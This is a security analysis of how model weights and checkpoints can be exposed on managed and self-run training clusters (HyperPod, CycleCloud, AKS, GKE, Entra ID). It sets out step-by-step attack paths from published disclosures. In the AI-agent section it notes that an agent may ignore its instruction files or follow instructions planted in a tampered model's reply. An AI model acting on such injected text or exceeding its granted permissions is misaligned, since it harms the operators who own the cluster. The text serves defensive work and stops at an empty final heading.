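Training jobs need their own storage permissions. On EKS, a job can get them through Pod Identity, separately from the node's role. *Multi-account support for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance*, a post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, combines Pod Identity with S3 Access Points, which give each user or application its own rules for a shared bucket, so the data can stay in a different AWS account from the cluster. As on plain EKS, an intruder who took over the main training job could still read its full checkpoint.

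### What a customer-managed disk key protects

HyperPod encrypts the disks attached to its nodes, and until August 2025 it used only keys that belonged to the service. Customers can now supply their own keys for a node's system disk and its additional disk, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes* (2025). The option works only in continuous provisioning mode, which was limited to EKS clusters when AWS announced it in *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports continuous provisioning for enhanced cluster operations* (2025).

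Because the nodes are in Amazon's account and the key is in the customer's, HyperPod needs permission to use the key across accounts. It gets this through grants, which let a particular party perform certain operations with a key. The customer gives the instance group's role permission to create grants, and HyperPod uses that permission when it adds nodes or patches their software. The example key policy in AWS's *Customer managed Amazon KMS key encryption for SageMaker HyperPod* allows grants only if they come through SageMaker and are for an AWS service, so a thief with the role's credentials should be unable to create a grant for their own account.

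The customer's key doesn't encrypt the disk directly. Each disk has a data key, and AWS stores that key only in encrypted form. When a node attaches the disk, AWS's key service uses the customer's key to decrypt the data key, and the physical host then keeps the data key in memory until the disk is detached. Suppose a developer suspects a break-in and disables the customer-managed key while a training job is running:

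| What happens next | Result |
|---|---|
| A running node reads or writes its attached disk | Works, because the host already has the data key |
| The job uses weights in GPU or host memory | Works, because the disk key doesn't protect memory |
| The job reads or writes a checkpoint in S3 | Works, unless S3 uses the same key |
| A node reboots without moving to another host | Probably works, because its disks stay attached |
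| HyperPod tries to add or replace a node | Should fail, because the new disk needs the key |
| HyperPod tries to patch the nodes' software | Should fail |
| Someone attaches a copy of the disk to another machine | Fails |

An attacker already on a node could therefore keep copying weights. HyperPod could no longer replace failed nodes, so the training run would stop once it ran out of spares. To shut out the attacker quickly, the developer would have to block the nodes' network traffic or delete the instance group. Blocking outbound traffic is probably the better first step, since it preserves the evidence on the nodes.

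AWS warns that if several instance groups share a key, the other groups' grants may let HyperPod keep scaling and patching a group after the customer revokes that group's grant. AWS recommends a separate key for each group. Customers can't switch an existing group to a new key, so they have to create another group and move the job there.

A customer-managed key offers some protection against the provider. If someone inside Amazon copied a disk and tried to attach it elsewhere, they would need the key service to decrypt the data key, and that request should appear in the customer's logs. But an intruder in HyperPod could request a new node in the usual way, and the key policy would have no basis for blocking the request. Key policies can normally check an encryption context, a set of labels that describes what the key will be used for. HyperPod doesn't support this, so the customer can't use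 it to approve some disks and reject others.

The customer-managed key also doesn't cover the fast local disks built into many GPU machines, which use separate keys generated by the hardware. Disabling the customer-managed key will not make any checkpoints the training software writes there unreadable.

### How Amazon hides Nova's weights from customers

Since July 2025, Amazon has let customers train its proprietary Nova models further on HyperPod. The customer pays for the GPUs and provides the training data. Amazon doesn't want to hand over the weights, so it requires these jobs to run in a restricted instance group, which AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes as "a specialized isolated environment".

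Restricted instance groups don't run the customer's setup scripts. AWS's *ClusterRestrictedInstanceGroupSpecification* allows up to 6,758 nodes in a group and lets the customer choose the group's role and network, but it has no setting for a script that would run as root. HyperPod stores the job's output in a service-managed S3 bucket. Customers can then run the finished model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models over the internet, without having the weights.

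AWS also blocks shell access. *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* says that "security controls" prevent customers from using SSH to check a machine's memory and GPU statistics. This applies to SageMaker training jobs, a related service whose machines last only as long as the job, but a shell on a HyperPod node would expose the weights just as easily. AWS News' *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups* (2026) says that customers of restricted groups instead get a dashboard with hardware metrics and "curated logs" of training progress and errors.

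Keeping the weights secret is harder for Amazon on Kubernetes, because a restricted group belongs to an EKS cluster that the customer administers, and an administrator can normally start a privileged pod on any node. AWS marks the restricted nodes with a taint, which keeps out pods that don't declare a toleration for it, but anyone who can create a pod can add that declaration. To protect the weights, Amazon must have another way to reject the customer's pods and commands. It probably uses software on the nodes, which it can install because it controls the account and the machine image.

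Restricted groups show that a company can let someone start and monitor a training job without letting them read the model. Amazon has to control the code that runs in these groups as well as block shells, and it supplies ready-made training recipes for customers to configure. AWS's sample policy lets jobs in these groups write to one of the customer's S3 buckets, so a customer who could run any code there might copy the weights into it. A program can also print the weights to the logs as text.

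A developer could apply similar rules to its own contractors by letting them submit approved jobs and read filtered logs. Such rules reduce flexibility. For example, Nova customers can't merge several custom versions of a model, and TensorBoard is the only monitoring tool that works with their SageMaker training jobs. Researchers inventing new training methods would struggle with such limits because they need to change the code and investigate unexpected failures.

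The same controls don't hide a customer's weights from Amazon, because Amazon enforces them. It owns the account that holds the nodes, supplies the machine image and can update the software that blocks access. A customer training its own model in such an environment would lock out its own researchers while Amazon kept these powers. Restricted groups also don't support customer-managed disk keys. To keep Amazon out, the customer would need attestation, in which the hardware proves what software a machine has started before the customer releases a key to it.

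### Letting an AI agent run the cluster

InstantStart, the open-source project that Zheng and colleagues describe, lets both people and AI agents create and manage HyperPod clusters through EKS. It runs in a container in the customer's account. People can use its web page, while agents use 38 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to software. Both interfaces call the same code.

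In the demonstration on HKU SPACE AI Hub, a user asks for a new cluster in one sentence. The agent checks which clusters exist, creates an EKS control plane and installs the required software. It then asks the user for the location, GPU type, number of machines and payment plan before creating a HyperPod cluster with one GPU node and attaching storage. When the agent diagnoses faults, its instructions require it to investigate without changing anything and to wait for approval before making repairs.

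Those instructions are text files, which the AI model can misread or ignore, so Zheng and colleagues say that the real security boundaries are IAM, Kubernetes permissions, network controls and the checks in InstantStart's own code. An agent might also read hostile text while working. For instance, after deploying a model, the demonstration agent sends it a test question and reads the reply. A tampered model could reply with instructions for the agent, whose permissions would limit the damage it could do by following them.

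InstantStart needs extensive permissions. For example, when a user turns on managed tiered checkpointing, InstantStart creates an IAM role and connects it to a Kubernetes service account. Its startup script gives the container the user's AWS and Kubernetes credentials, so an intruder who took over the container could probably use the same permissions to give a new pod access to the checkpoints.

InstantStart's setup template also allows connections to its web page from anywhere on the internet. The post tells users to restrict this before any real work and to connect through Systems Manager instead. A developer who skipped that step would expose a control panel for its training cluster to the internet.

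InstantStart shares one S3 bucket between the developer's workspace and the training pods, so a researcher can edit a script and run it in the next job without building a new container image. An attacker who could write to that bucket could change the training run in the same way. Checking the image's signature or digest would not reveal the change, because the script isn't part of the image.

Since November 2025, AWS has offered another way for AI agents to manage HyperPod, the SageMaker AI MCP Server. It can create and delete clusters, update the nodes' software and remove nodes. AWS Labs' *Amazon SageMaker AI MCP Server* contradicts itself about the default settings, saying in one place that the server can make changes by default and in another that it is read-only. One sample configuration also lets the agent use both cluster management tools without asking the user. A developer can avoid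 relying on these settings by giving the server a read-only IAM role and using a separate role when someone wants the agent to make a change.

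## Azure CycleCloud: a control plane the customer runs, and its flaws from 2022 to 2026

Azure CycleCloud is a web application that creates and manages computing clusters on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft, customers install it themselves, usually on a virtual machine in their own Azure subscription (a container for cloud resources that share billing and access rules). Microsoft writes the software and releases updates, which customers have to install.

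OffSeq's *CVE-2026-58279*, a security database entry on a CycleCloud flaw, includes incorrect machine-generated advice that Microsoft fixes the flaw on its own servers because CycleCloud is a cloud service. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57969* contains the same error about a more serious flaw. Both entries also list the version to upgrade to, but a customer who believed the advice would leave its server unpatched. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-57969* (2026), a record from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, links to the packages that customers need.

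CycleCloud is part of the control plane because it determines which machines exist, what software they start with and which storage they can reach. Microsoft doesn't operate it, so it is outside the managed layer. An intruder in CycleCloud would have much the same powers over a training cluster as one in HyperPod, but with CycleCloud the customer is responsible for keeping intruders out and detecting them.

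### How CycleCloud builds a Slurm cluster

CycleCloud creates the machines that run Slurm or another scheduler, then adds and removes nodes as the queue changes, but it doesn't schedule jobs itself. Administrators describe the cluster in a template, and Microsoft supplies templates for Slurm and several other schedulers. *Azure CycleCloud 8.8 and CCWS 1.2 at SC25 and Ignite* (anhoward, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, promotes the software for AI as well as scientific computing.

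A Slurm cluster takes shape in five steps:

1. CycleCloud calls Azure Resource Manager, the Azure service that creates and changes cloud resources, to start a head node for the Slurm controller.
2. A researcher connects to a login node over SSH and submits a job to Slurm.
3. If the job needs more nodes than the cluster has, a plugin requests them from CycleCloud, which has Azure create them.
4. On each new node, an agent called Jetpack downloads setup files from a storage account known as the locker and runs the setup scripts as root.
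5. The node mounts the shared file systems and joins the Slurm cluster.

Microsoft also offers a template called Azure CycleCloud Workspace for Slurm, which sets up the CycleCloud server, network, storage and a Slurm cluster. It can add a managed Lustre file system, a likely place for checkpoints. Microsoft says the whole workspace runs in the customer's own part of Azure, so it isn't a managed service either.

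The Slurm controller runs on a separate machine from CycleCloud, so jobs should keep running if the CycleCloud server goes down. But Slurm could not get new nodes, so a large training run would stop once it had used up its spares.

### What CycleCloud's identity can do

CycleCloud needs permission to create machines. It usually gets this from a managed identity, an account that Azure attaches to a virtual machine so that programs on it can call Azure without a stored password.

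According to Microsoft's *Using Managed Identities*, the simplest option is to give the server's identity two roles over the whole subscription: Contributor, which allows almost any change to the subscription's resources, and Storage Blob Data Contributor, which allows reading, writing and deleting files in Blob Storage, Azure's equivalent of S3. With these roles, anyone who took over the server could read every checkpoint in the subscription's Blob Storage, including those of models never trained on a CycleCloud cluster, unless network rules blocked the connection.

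Microsoft acknowledges that the Contributor role grants more permissions than CycleCloud needs, and publishes a custom role that covers all the software's features. Customers can remove more permissions from this role and apply it to a single resource group, a named set of resources within the subscription.

| What an intruder with CycleCloud's identity could do | Contributor, whole subscription | Full custom role, whole subscription | Trimmed custom role, one resource group |
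|---|---|---|---|
| Create machines and run commands on them | Yes | Yes | Within the group |
| Obtain the keys to storage accounts | Yes | Yes | Within the group |
| Change network firewall rules | Yes | Yes | Within the group |
| Grant roles to itself or others | No | Yes | No |
| Delete whole resource groups | Yes | Yes | No |

The full custom role is more dangerous than Contributor in one respect. Azure doesn't let Contributors grant roles, but the custom role includes every operation on role assignments, so an intruder could probably make their own account an owner of the subscription. That account would keep its access after the customer repaired the CycleCloud server. Customers can remove the role-assignment permissions if CycleCloud doesn't assign managed identities to their nodes. Microsoft recommends against removing them because future versions of CycleCloud will need to assign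 those identities.

Outbound limits on EKS can survive a compromised API server, but CycleCloud's identity can rewrite firewall rules on any network within its reach, so an intruder could open a path out for stolen weights. A developer can avoid this by putting its outbound firewall, logs and old checkpoints in another subscription, where CycleCloud has no permissions.

The checkpoints of the model in training are harder to protect, because CycleCloud's role lets it attach existing managed identities to the machines it creates. An intruder could start a new machine with the training job's identity and read the checkpoints.

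### The locker

The locker holds the scripts that configure each node, and it is as attractive a target as the S3 bucket that holds HyperPod's lifecycle scripts.

Microsoft's *Azure CycleCloud Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024), published in August, describes a flaw of this kind. Someone with permission to run commands on the CycleCloud installation could send a request that returned the credentials for its storage account. They could then upload malicious scripts and have them run as root on any cluster in the installation.

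Nodes traditionally open the locker with tokens that CycleCloud derives from the storage account's shared key. Microsoft says a later release lets them use a managed identity instead. With that option, the nodes need only read access, and CycleCloud turns off shared keys on the new storage accounts it creates. An intruder on one node could then read the setup files but not change them. CycleCloud still needs write access, so an intruder on its server could change the files.

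Microsoft suggests giving the nodes' identity read access to the whole storage account that holds the locker. Developers should therefore store checkpoints in a different account, because otherwise every node that uses this identity, including those for small experiments, could read them.

### Published flaws

Microsoft issued advisories on at least eleven CycleCloud flaws between November 2022 and September 2026. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws. The severity scores are out of 10 and combine how easy a flaw is to exploit with the damage to secrecy, integrity and availability.

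| Published | Flaw | Severity | Access needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | CVE-2022-41085 | 7.5 | The restricted network and a guessed password | Administrator rights |
| April 2024 | CVE-2024-29993 | 8.8 | User role | SuperUser role |
| July 2024 | CVE-2024-38092 | 8.8 | User role | Administrator role |
| August 2024 | CVE-2024-38195 | 7.8 | Permission to run commands on the installation | Storage credentials, then root on any cluster |
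| September 2024 | CVE-2024-43469 | 8.8 | Basic user | Root on any cluster, sometimes administrator credentials |
| November 2024 | CVE-2024-43602 | 9.9 | Basic user | Root on any cluster, sometimes administrator credentials |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-57969 | 8.8 | Low-privileged account | Greater privileges |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-58279 | 6.5 | Low-privileged account | Greater privileges, with unauthorised changes |
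| August 2026 | CVE-2026-65806 | 6.5 | Low-privileged account | Disclosure of credentials |
| August 2026 | CVE-2026-70340 | 8.1 | Cluster Creator role | Control of another user's cluster |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-77909 | 7.7 | Low-privileged account | Disclosure of credentials |

Microsoft knew of no attacks that used any of these flaws when it published the advisories. This is weak evidence that there were none, because Microsoft doesn't run these servers and might never hear about a break-in.

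Ten of the eleven flaws require an existing account, so they mainly help a contractor, a junior researcher or somebody with a stolen password. Microsoft's *CVE-2022-41085 Azure CycleCloud Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* describes the exception, in which an attacker who had reached the restricted network could gain administrator rights by brute-forcing a login.

CycleCloud now locks an account for five minutes after five failed login attempts within 60 seconds, according to *Azure CycleCloud*, Microsoft's guide to securing the software. Someone who made four attempts a minute would stay under this limit and could try 5,760 passwords a day, which would be enough to find a common password but not a long random one.

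The two flaws from April and July 2024 gave ordinary users control of the CycleCloud application. Microsoft's *Azure CycleCloud Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024) covers the April flaw, which affected only version 8.6.0. A second Microsoft advisory with the same title, *Azure CycleCloud Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024), covers the July flaw, which affected versions back to 7.9.0. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-38092* (2024) lists the July flaw's severity as 8.8. Microsoft credits its discovery to Christian Bortone of the German drug and chemicals company Merck KGaA.

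Earlier, Microsoft's *Generally available* (2021) announced fixes for another flaw that gave users extra privileges and for a service account with more permissions than it needed.

### CVE-2024-43602: from basic user to root

The most severe flaw in the table let a basic user change a cluster's configuration. Microsoft's November advisory, *Azure CycleCloud Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024), classes it as improper authorization, meaning the software didn't correctly check whether the user was allowed to do what they asked.

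Suppose a contractor has a basic account on a CycleCloud installation that manages two clusters, one for small experiments and one for the company's main model. The main cluster keeps its checkpoints on a Lustre file system that every node mounts. An attack could go like this:

1. The contractor logs in normally and sends a specially crafted request that changes a cluster's configuration.
2. The change gives the contractor root permissions and the ability to run commands on any cluster in the installation, including the main one.
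3. On a training node, the contractor finds out which Linux user owns the checkpoints and starts a process as that user. The file server normally trusts the node's report of who is asking, so it returns the files.
4. The contractor copies the checkpoints out, or edits one and waits for the job to restart from it.

Microsoft describes the first two steps, and the rest follows from how Slurm clusters usually share files. The contractor wouldn't need a bug in Slurm, Linux or Lustre. With root on the nodes, they could also read the part of the model in memory and use any managed identity attached to the machines.

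In some cases the flaw also exposed administrator credentials. Installing the update wouldn't invalidate stolen credentials, so a developer who suspected an attack would also have to replace them and check for new accounts and altered templates or setup scripts.

Two months earlier, Microsoft had described another flaw in exactly the same words. Microsoft's *CVE-2024-43469 Azure CycleCloud Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* classes it as code injection and gives it a base score of 8.8. The inputs to the two scores differ only in "scope", which records whether a flaw can harm systems beyond the vulnerable software's authority. Since both flaws gave root on every cluster, the gap between 8.8 and 9.9 is probably a poor guide to which was more dangerous to a training run.

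Version 8.6.4 fixed the September flaw but was still vulnerable to the November one. A customer who installed it on August 30, its release date, could not fix the November flaw until version 8.6.5 came out 55 days later, on October 24. Microsoft's list of affected versions goes back to 8.0.0, from May 2020, so the November flaw may have existed for more than four years.

### The 2026 flaws

Microsoft credits researchers at XBreach.ai with finding all five flaws it published between July and September 2026. The public descriptions are short and mostly leave out which function or credential was involved. Only Microsoft and the researchers know some of the details that determine what an attacker could do with a mounted checkpoint.

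CVE-2026-57969 has the highest severity score of these flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-57969* describes it as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. If the function could change a cluster or start a node, a low-privileged user could get root on a machine that mounts the checkpoints, then read, alter or delete them.

**CVE-2026-58279** involves a missing permission check. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-58279* reports that the flaw's score counts only damage to integrity, so the clearest danger is that someone changes the training run without stealing anything. But the score measures direct effects, and an unauthorised change to a setup script could lead to theft later. The score also indicates that proof-of-concept attack code exists, though STAR Labs had not found any in public.

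Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65806 Azure CycleCloud Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another missing permission check, which could disclose credentials. A Blob Storage credential might give an attacker direct access to checkpoints stored there, but not to a Lustre file system. To reach a mounted checkpoint, the attacker would need a credential that let them log in to a node or change what it runs.

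**CVE-2026-70340** lets a user with the Cluster Creator role overwrite someone else's cluster, even an administrator's, and become its owner. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-70340 Azure CycleCloud Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* lists no impact on confidentiality but says the attacker could run code with the access available within that cluster. If the cluster can still mount the checkpoints after the takeover, the attacker could presumably read them. This attack would be easier to notice than the others, because overwriting the cluster could disrupt the training run and would change the cluster's recorded owner.

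**CVE-2026-77909** also exposes credentials, this time because CycleCloud didn't protect them well enough. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-77909* lists the flaw's scope as changed, which means the harm can extend beyond CycleCloud. That would make sense if the exposed credentials included a password or key for storage or another cloud service. NCSC-NL warned that a logged-in attacker could obtain credentials over the network.

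Some public records of these flaws are confusing. The NCSC-NL record on CVE-2026-57969 includes Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, but also carries an unexplained "exploited" tag. The tag is probably an error, since OffSeq had found no reports of exploitation by November 28, 2026. Lutra Security's *Azure CycleCloud Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the versions affected by CVE-2026-77909 as 8.9.2 up to but not including 8.9.2, a range that contains no versions. Microsoft's other advisories suggest that the flaw affects all versions before 8.9.2. A scanner that took the range literally could report a vulnerable server as safe.

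Two updates appear to fix the whole series. Version 8.9.1 fixed the two July flaws and the cluster-takeover flaw that Microsoft disclosed in August, and version 8.9.2 fixed the two flaws that expose credentials.

### How quickly customers can patch

Microsoft plans to release a new version of CycleCloud every month but sometimes skips one, and it advises customers to schedule maintenance windows to install updates (Microsoft). It released five versions in 2025 (Microsoft).

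In 2024, each fix came out before its advisory:

| Flaw | Fixed version released | Advisory published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-29993 | April 4 | April 9 | 5 |
| CVE-2024-38092 | May 31 | July 9 | 39 |
| CVE-2024-38195 | July 18 | August 13 | 26 |
| CVE-2024-43469 | August 30 | September 10 | 11 |
| CVE-2024-43602 | October 24 | November 12 | 19 |

Customers who installed every release within a few days would have had the fix before the public learned of the flaw, but those who waited for a security warning would have gone without it for up to 39 days. During that time, an attacker could have compared the old and new versions to work out what Microsoft had fixed.

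Updating CycleCloud is probably less disruptive than updating Slurm, because the training job doesn't pass through the CycleCloud server. A company can install each release promptly, even during a long run, provided someone tests it first. Servers that nobody updates are a bigger problem. Microsoft retired version 7 in September 2023, and it told customers still on that version to migrate to version 8 when it disclosed the July 2024 flaw.

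The customer also depends on Microsoft to update the third-party software that CycleCloud includes. The release that added managed identities for lockers also replaced a version of the Tomcat web server that had known flaws. Microsoft says a 2026 release resolved two flaws with CVE numbers from 2020 and 2023. Before that release, Microsoft's Java files in CycleCloud were not digitally signed, which made it harder for a customer to check that nobody had altered them.

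### Is it safer to run the control plane oneself?

CycleCloud's main advantage is that fewer of Microsoft's staff and services have routine control over the cluster. Microsoft employees don't operate the customer's CycleCloud server or Slurm controller. There is no shared CycleCloud service from which an intruder could reach many companies at once, and a bad update reaches a customer only when that customer installs it. The customer can also inspect the server, shut it down in an emergency and keep its own logs. AWS doesn't let customers do this with the machines behind EKS or PCS.

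Microsoft still controls much of the infrastructure under CycleCloud, including the physical hosts and the storage. CycleCloud calls Azure Resource Manager for every machine, and Azure checks CycleCloud's identity through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. An intruder with enough control of Resource Manager or Entra ID could probably run commands on the training nodes without touching CycleCloud. Researchers have found serious flaws in Entra ID. CycleCloud can start nodes as confidential virtual machines (Microsoft), which encrypt their memory to keep the provider's host from reading it, but this doesn't stop someone with root inside the machine.

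The customer alone must defend the CycleCloud server, which has broad rights over the customer's cloud account. The default installation uses unencrypted HTTP, so someone who could watch the network traffic might capture an administrator's password. Microsoft recommends turning on encryption and keeping the server off the internet. The customer also has to detect misuse. Azure's activity log records most management operations, including requests for storage keys and new role assignments, and the customer could set alerts for both. An intruder who used CycleCloud's identity to start another node would be harder to spot, because CycleCloud routinely starts nodes itself.

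OpenAI's early clusters show that a capable company can run its own control plane at large scale. In January 2018, OpenAI's blog described a Kubernetes cluster of 2,500 nodes on Azure, and three years later it described one of 7,500 nodes, used for models such as GPT-3. The later clusters had five API servers and five etcd servers on dedicated machines. OpenAI's engineers had to solve problems that a managed service would normally handle. For example, when the earlier cluster passed 500 nodes, they traced timeouts to etcd's slow disk writes and moved its database to local disks.

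Those posts are mostly about performance and reliability, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI's arrangement was secure. They are also old. In a more recent arrangement, Anthropic runs its own scheduler on top of AWS's managed control plane.

Running CycleCloud may be a reasonable way for a company with a strong infrastructure team to reduce its exposure to the provider. The flaws above are probably a greater danger to a small developer than a rogue Microsoft employee, and a managed service that the provider patches would be safer.

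A company that chooses CycleCloud can avoid much of the danger by limiting who has a CycleCloud account. Researchers can submit jobs through Slurm's login nodes, using Linux accounts kept in a separate directory service, so that only a few administrators need to log in to CycleCloud. A contractor without a CycleCloud account could not directly exploit the ten flaws that require one.

Microsoft also advises against sharing an installation "across trust boundaries", because its internal permissions may not keep users apart. The main training run should therefore have its own CycleCloud server, with an identity that has no rights over the resources used for experiments. CVE-2024-43602 gave an attacker root on every cluster in one installation, so with separate servers, a contractor who exploited it on the experimental server would not have reached the main model that way.

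## Published breaks of managed Kubernetes and cloud identity

CycleCloud's customers install its security fixes themselves, but in a managed Kubernetes service the provider patches the control plane, and customers may not hear about a flaw until the provider has fixed it. Four disclosures between 2021 and 2025 show how an attacker could have used a small foothold to get a cluster's credentials, and whether reserved machines would have made any difference. Microsoft and Google have fixed all four flaws, but researchers have since found similar mistakes.

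### Azurescape: from one container to a shared control plane

Azure Container Instances (ACI) lets customers run containers without managing any machines. In 2021, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, found that anyone with an Azure account could take over the Kubernetes clusters it ran on.

Microsoft had expected hostile customers, so it gave each customer's container its own node, a virtual machine that nobody else used. But many customers' nodes shared one control plane. The cluster in Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* had about 120 nodes and 100 customer pods. The attack had three steps:

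1. The researchers uploaded a container that exploited a known flaw in runC, the program that starts containers. ACI was using a version of runC from October 2016, and Unit 42 had already written about the flaw in 2019. Their code escaped from the container and gained root on the node.
2. They asked Azure to run a command in their container, which is an ordinary feature of the service. A Microsoft program called the bridge passed the request to their node, along with the token for the bridge's own service account.
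3. That token let its holder run commands in any pod in the cluster, including the one that contained the API server. The researchers used it to open a shell there, which gave them control of every customer's containers in the cluster.

Microsoft designed the node to confine a hostile container, so the escape from the container did not defeat the design. The serious mistake was that the bridge sent a powerful token to a machine that a hostile customer might control. The nodes accepted requests without a token, so the bridge didn't need to send one. Unit 42 suggests that this behavior was left over from an older version of the software.

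The researchers first tried a 2018 Kubernetes flaw that lets a compromised node redirect commands to other machines. The attack failed because Microsoft had copied the fix into the bridge, although the clusters still ran Kubernetes versions from 2017 and 2018.

After reporting the token, Unit 42 found another way to reach the API server. The bridge looked up each node's address in a record that the node could edit, and it didn't check that the entry was an address. A specially written entry made the bridge run the attacker's command in the API server's pod instead of in the attacker's own container. Microsoft fixed both problems by changing the bridge to stop sending its token to nodes and to check the addresses.

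Microsoft's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) reports that the company found no unauthorised access to customer data. Microsoft notified customers whose containers had run on the same clusters as the researchers' and advised them to revoke any privileged credentials deployed before August 31, 2021. Palo Alto Networks' *What You Need to Know About Azurescape* also reports no known attacks.

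A separate control plane for each customer, which EKS and GKE both provide, would have helped a great deal, because the attacker would have taken over a cluster that contained only their own work. Reserved nodes would not have helped, since ACI's customers already had them. Separate control planes don't protect a company from its own users, though. If a company's private cluster had a similar flaw, a contractor could use it to get from a small experiment to the main training run.

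A few months later, other researchers escaped from an ACI container through the same runC flaw, which Microsoft had not removed everywhere. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (2022) reports that they could not reach other customers because each account had its own node. They stopped looking once Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2022, so their result is only modest evidence that the boundary between customers had become secure.

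### The AKS flaw: a pod that could pose as any node

A new node has to prove that it belongs to the cluster before the control plane gives it a certificate. Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), Microsoft's counterpart to EKS, handled this by putting a secret called a bootstrap token in each node's setup script, and any machine with the token could request to join.

Researchers at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found that an attacker who could run commands in one pod could read the script, even without root or special network settings (McClendon, McNamara and Paullus, 2024, *"WireServing" Up Credentials*). The flaw affected AKS clusters that used Azure's own options for both networking and network policy.

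The pod could contact WireServer, an undocumented service that Azure uses to set up virtual machines, and obtain the key that decrypts the setup script. The script contained a bootstrap token that let the attacker request a certificate for any node in the cluster, and AKS signed such requests automatically. Since a node can read the secrets of its own pods, the attacker could impersonate each active node in turn and collect every secret that the cluster's running workloads used.

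On a training cluster, those secrets might include a password for the checkpoint storage. Kubernetes also normally lets a node request tokens for the service accounts of its pods, so the attacker could probably have obtained the training job's workload identity. The flaw did not directly expose weights in memory, but an attacker who could read the checkpoints could copy the weights from there.

The security company CyberCX had already described part of the route, how to read these encrypted settings, in May 2023, 15 months before Mandiant's post. McClendon and colleagues report that Microsoft has fixed the underlying issue but don't describe the fix. A customer could have blocked the attack with a network policy that let pods reach only the services they needed.

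GKE had the same problem earlier. In 2018, Google began hiding the bootstrap credentials from pods, and since January 2021 new clusters have by default required each node to prove its identity with a virtual security chip. On those clusters, an attacker needs root on a node to get a certificate, and can get one only for that node.

The AKS attack takes place entirely inside one customer's cluster, so hardware not shared with other customers wouldn't have prevented it. Keeping a contractor's experiments on separate nodes of the same cluster wouldn't have helped either, because the token worked for every node. The developer would have needed a separate cluster for the experiments.

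### The GKE flaw: two add-ons from Google

In 2023, Unit 42 combined weaknesses in Fluent Bit and Anthos Service Mesh, two programs that Google supplies for GKE clusters. Fluent Bit collects logs and runs on every node by default. Anthos Service Mesh is optional and manages traffic between services.

Unit 42's *Dual Privilege Escalation Chain* explains that each program had more access than it needed. Fluent Bit could read a directory that held the Kubernetes tokens of all the pods on its node as well as their logs. The service mesh's component on each node needed broad permissions during installation, including permission to create pods, and kept them afterwards.

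An attacker first had to take over the Fluent Bit container or escape from another container to the node. They could then read the mesh component's token and use it to create a pod under a powerful built-in service account. Fluent Bit's access would let them read that pod's token too. The built-in account can add permissions to existing roles, including its own, so the attacker could become cluster administrator and use a privileged pod to read the weights from memory.

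Google fixed both weaknesses on December 14, 2023, three months after Unit 42 reported them. It limited Fluent Bit to the logs it needed and removed the mesh's excess permissions, which Google already knew about from an internal report. According to TechRadar's *Google Cloud says it has fixed a significant security flaw*, Google stressed that an attacker would first have to compromise something in the cluster and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

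Google's point about the initial compromise is fair, but many training clusters let researchers and contractors run their own code, so an attacker may need only one container escape. It is more reassuring that many training clusters probably never installed a service mesh, which is mostly useful for web services. Even without a mesh, the Fluent Bit weakness exposed the tokens of other pods on the same node, though what an attacker could do with each token depended on its permissions.

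Dedicated nodes would not have stopped this attack, because Google's agents run on those nodes too. Unit 42 points out that customers cannot control the settings or permissions of the pods these agents run in. Customers could have declined the service mesh, but Fluent Bit came with the cluster.

### Actor tokens: a fault in the identity service

Entra ID keeps each organisation's users and permissions in a separate directory called a tenant. In July 2025, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could act as any user in almost any tenant. The possible exceptions were the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which he could not test.

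*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) traces the problem to undocumented credentials called actor tokens. Microsoft services such as Exchange, the company's email system, used these tokens to act for a user in another Microsoft service. The service attached the token to an unsigned message that named the user. Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing tenants, did not check that the named user belonged to the tenant the token came from. Mollema could therefore request a token in his own test tenant and name an administrator in someone else's.

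The attacker needed a tenant of their own, the victim's tenant ID and the internal number of one user in the victim's tenant. Tenant IDs are public. Entra ID assigns user numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess a valid one in minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a faster route, because the record of a guest from another tenant includes their user number in that tenant. By following guest accounts from tenant to tenant, an attacker could have gathered, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most tenants, though Mollema tested the individual steps only in his own tenants.

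An attacker who impersonated a Global Administrator, the highest role in a tenant, could have granted themselves rights over the organisation's Azure subscriptions. They could then have requested the keys to the checkpoint storage or run commands on the training nodes. This would have worked against AKS, CycleCloud or a cluster the developer had built by hand on Azure virtual machines, because Azure relies on Entra ID to identify users in all three cases.

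The victim would have had trouble seeing the early stages, because Entra ID did not log the creation of actor tokens and Azure AD Graph did not log read-only requests. The tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and they bypassed the sign-in rules that many companies set for administrators. Changes did usually leave a record, which combined the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft product such as Exchange. To steal weights, the attacker would probably have had to make a change, such as granting a role, and a developer with an alert on new role assignments might have caught that.

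Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after Mollema's report and added further restrictions in August. It told him that it had found no sign of abuse in its internal records. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the flaw's public catalogue entry, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft told customers in a notice on September 4 that they didn't need to do anything, which was correct for patching. SecurityWeek objected that the notice disguised how serious the flaw had been. A developer who read only the notice would have had no reason to check its logs for the odd entries that Mollema described.

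### Newer flaws in 2025 and 2026

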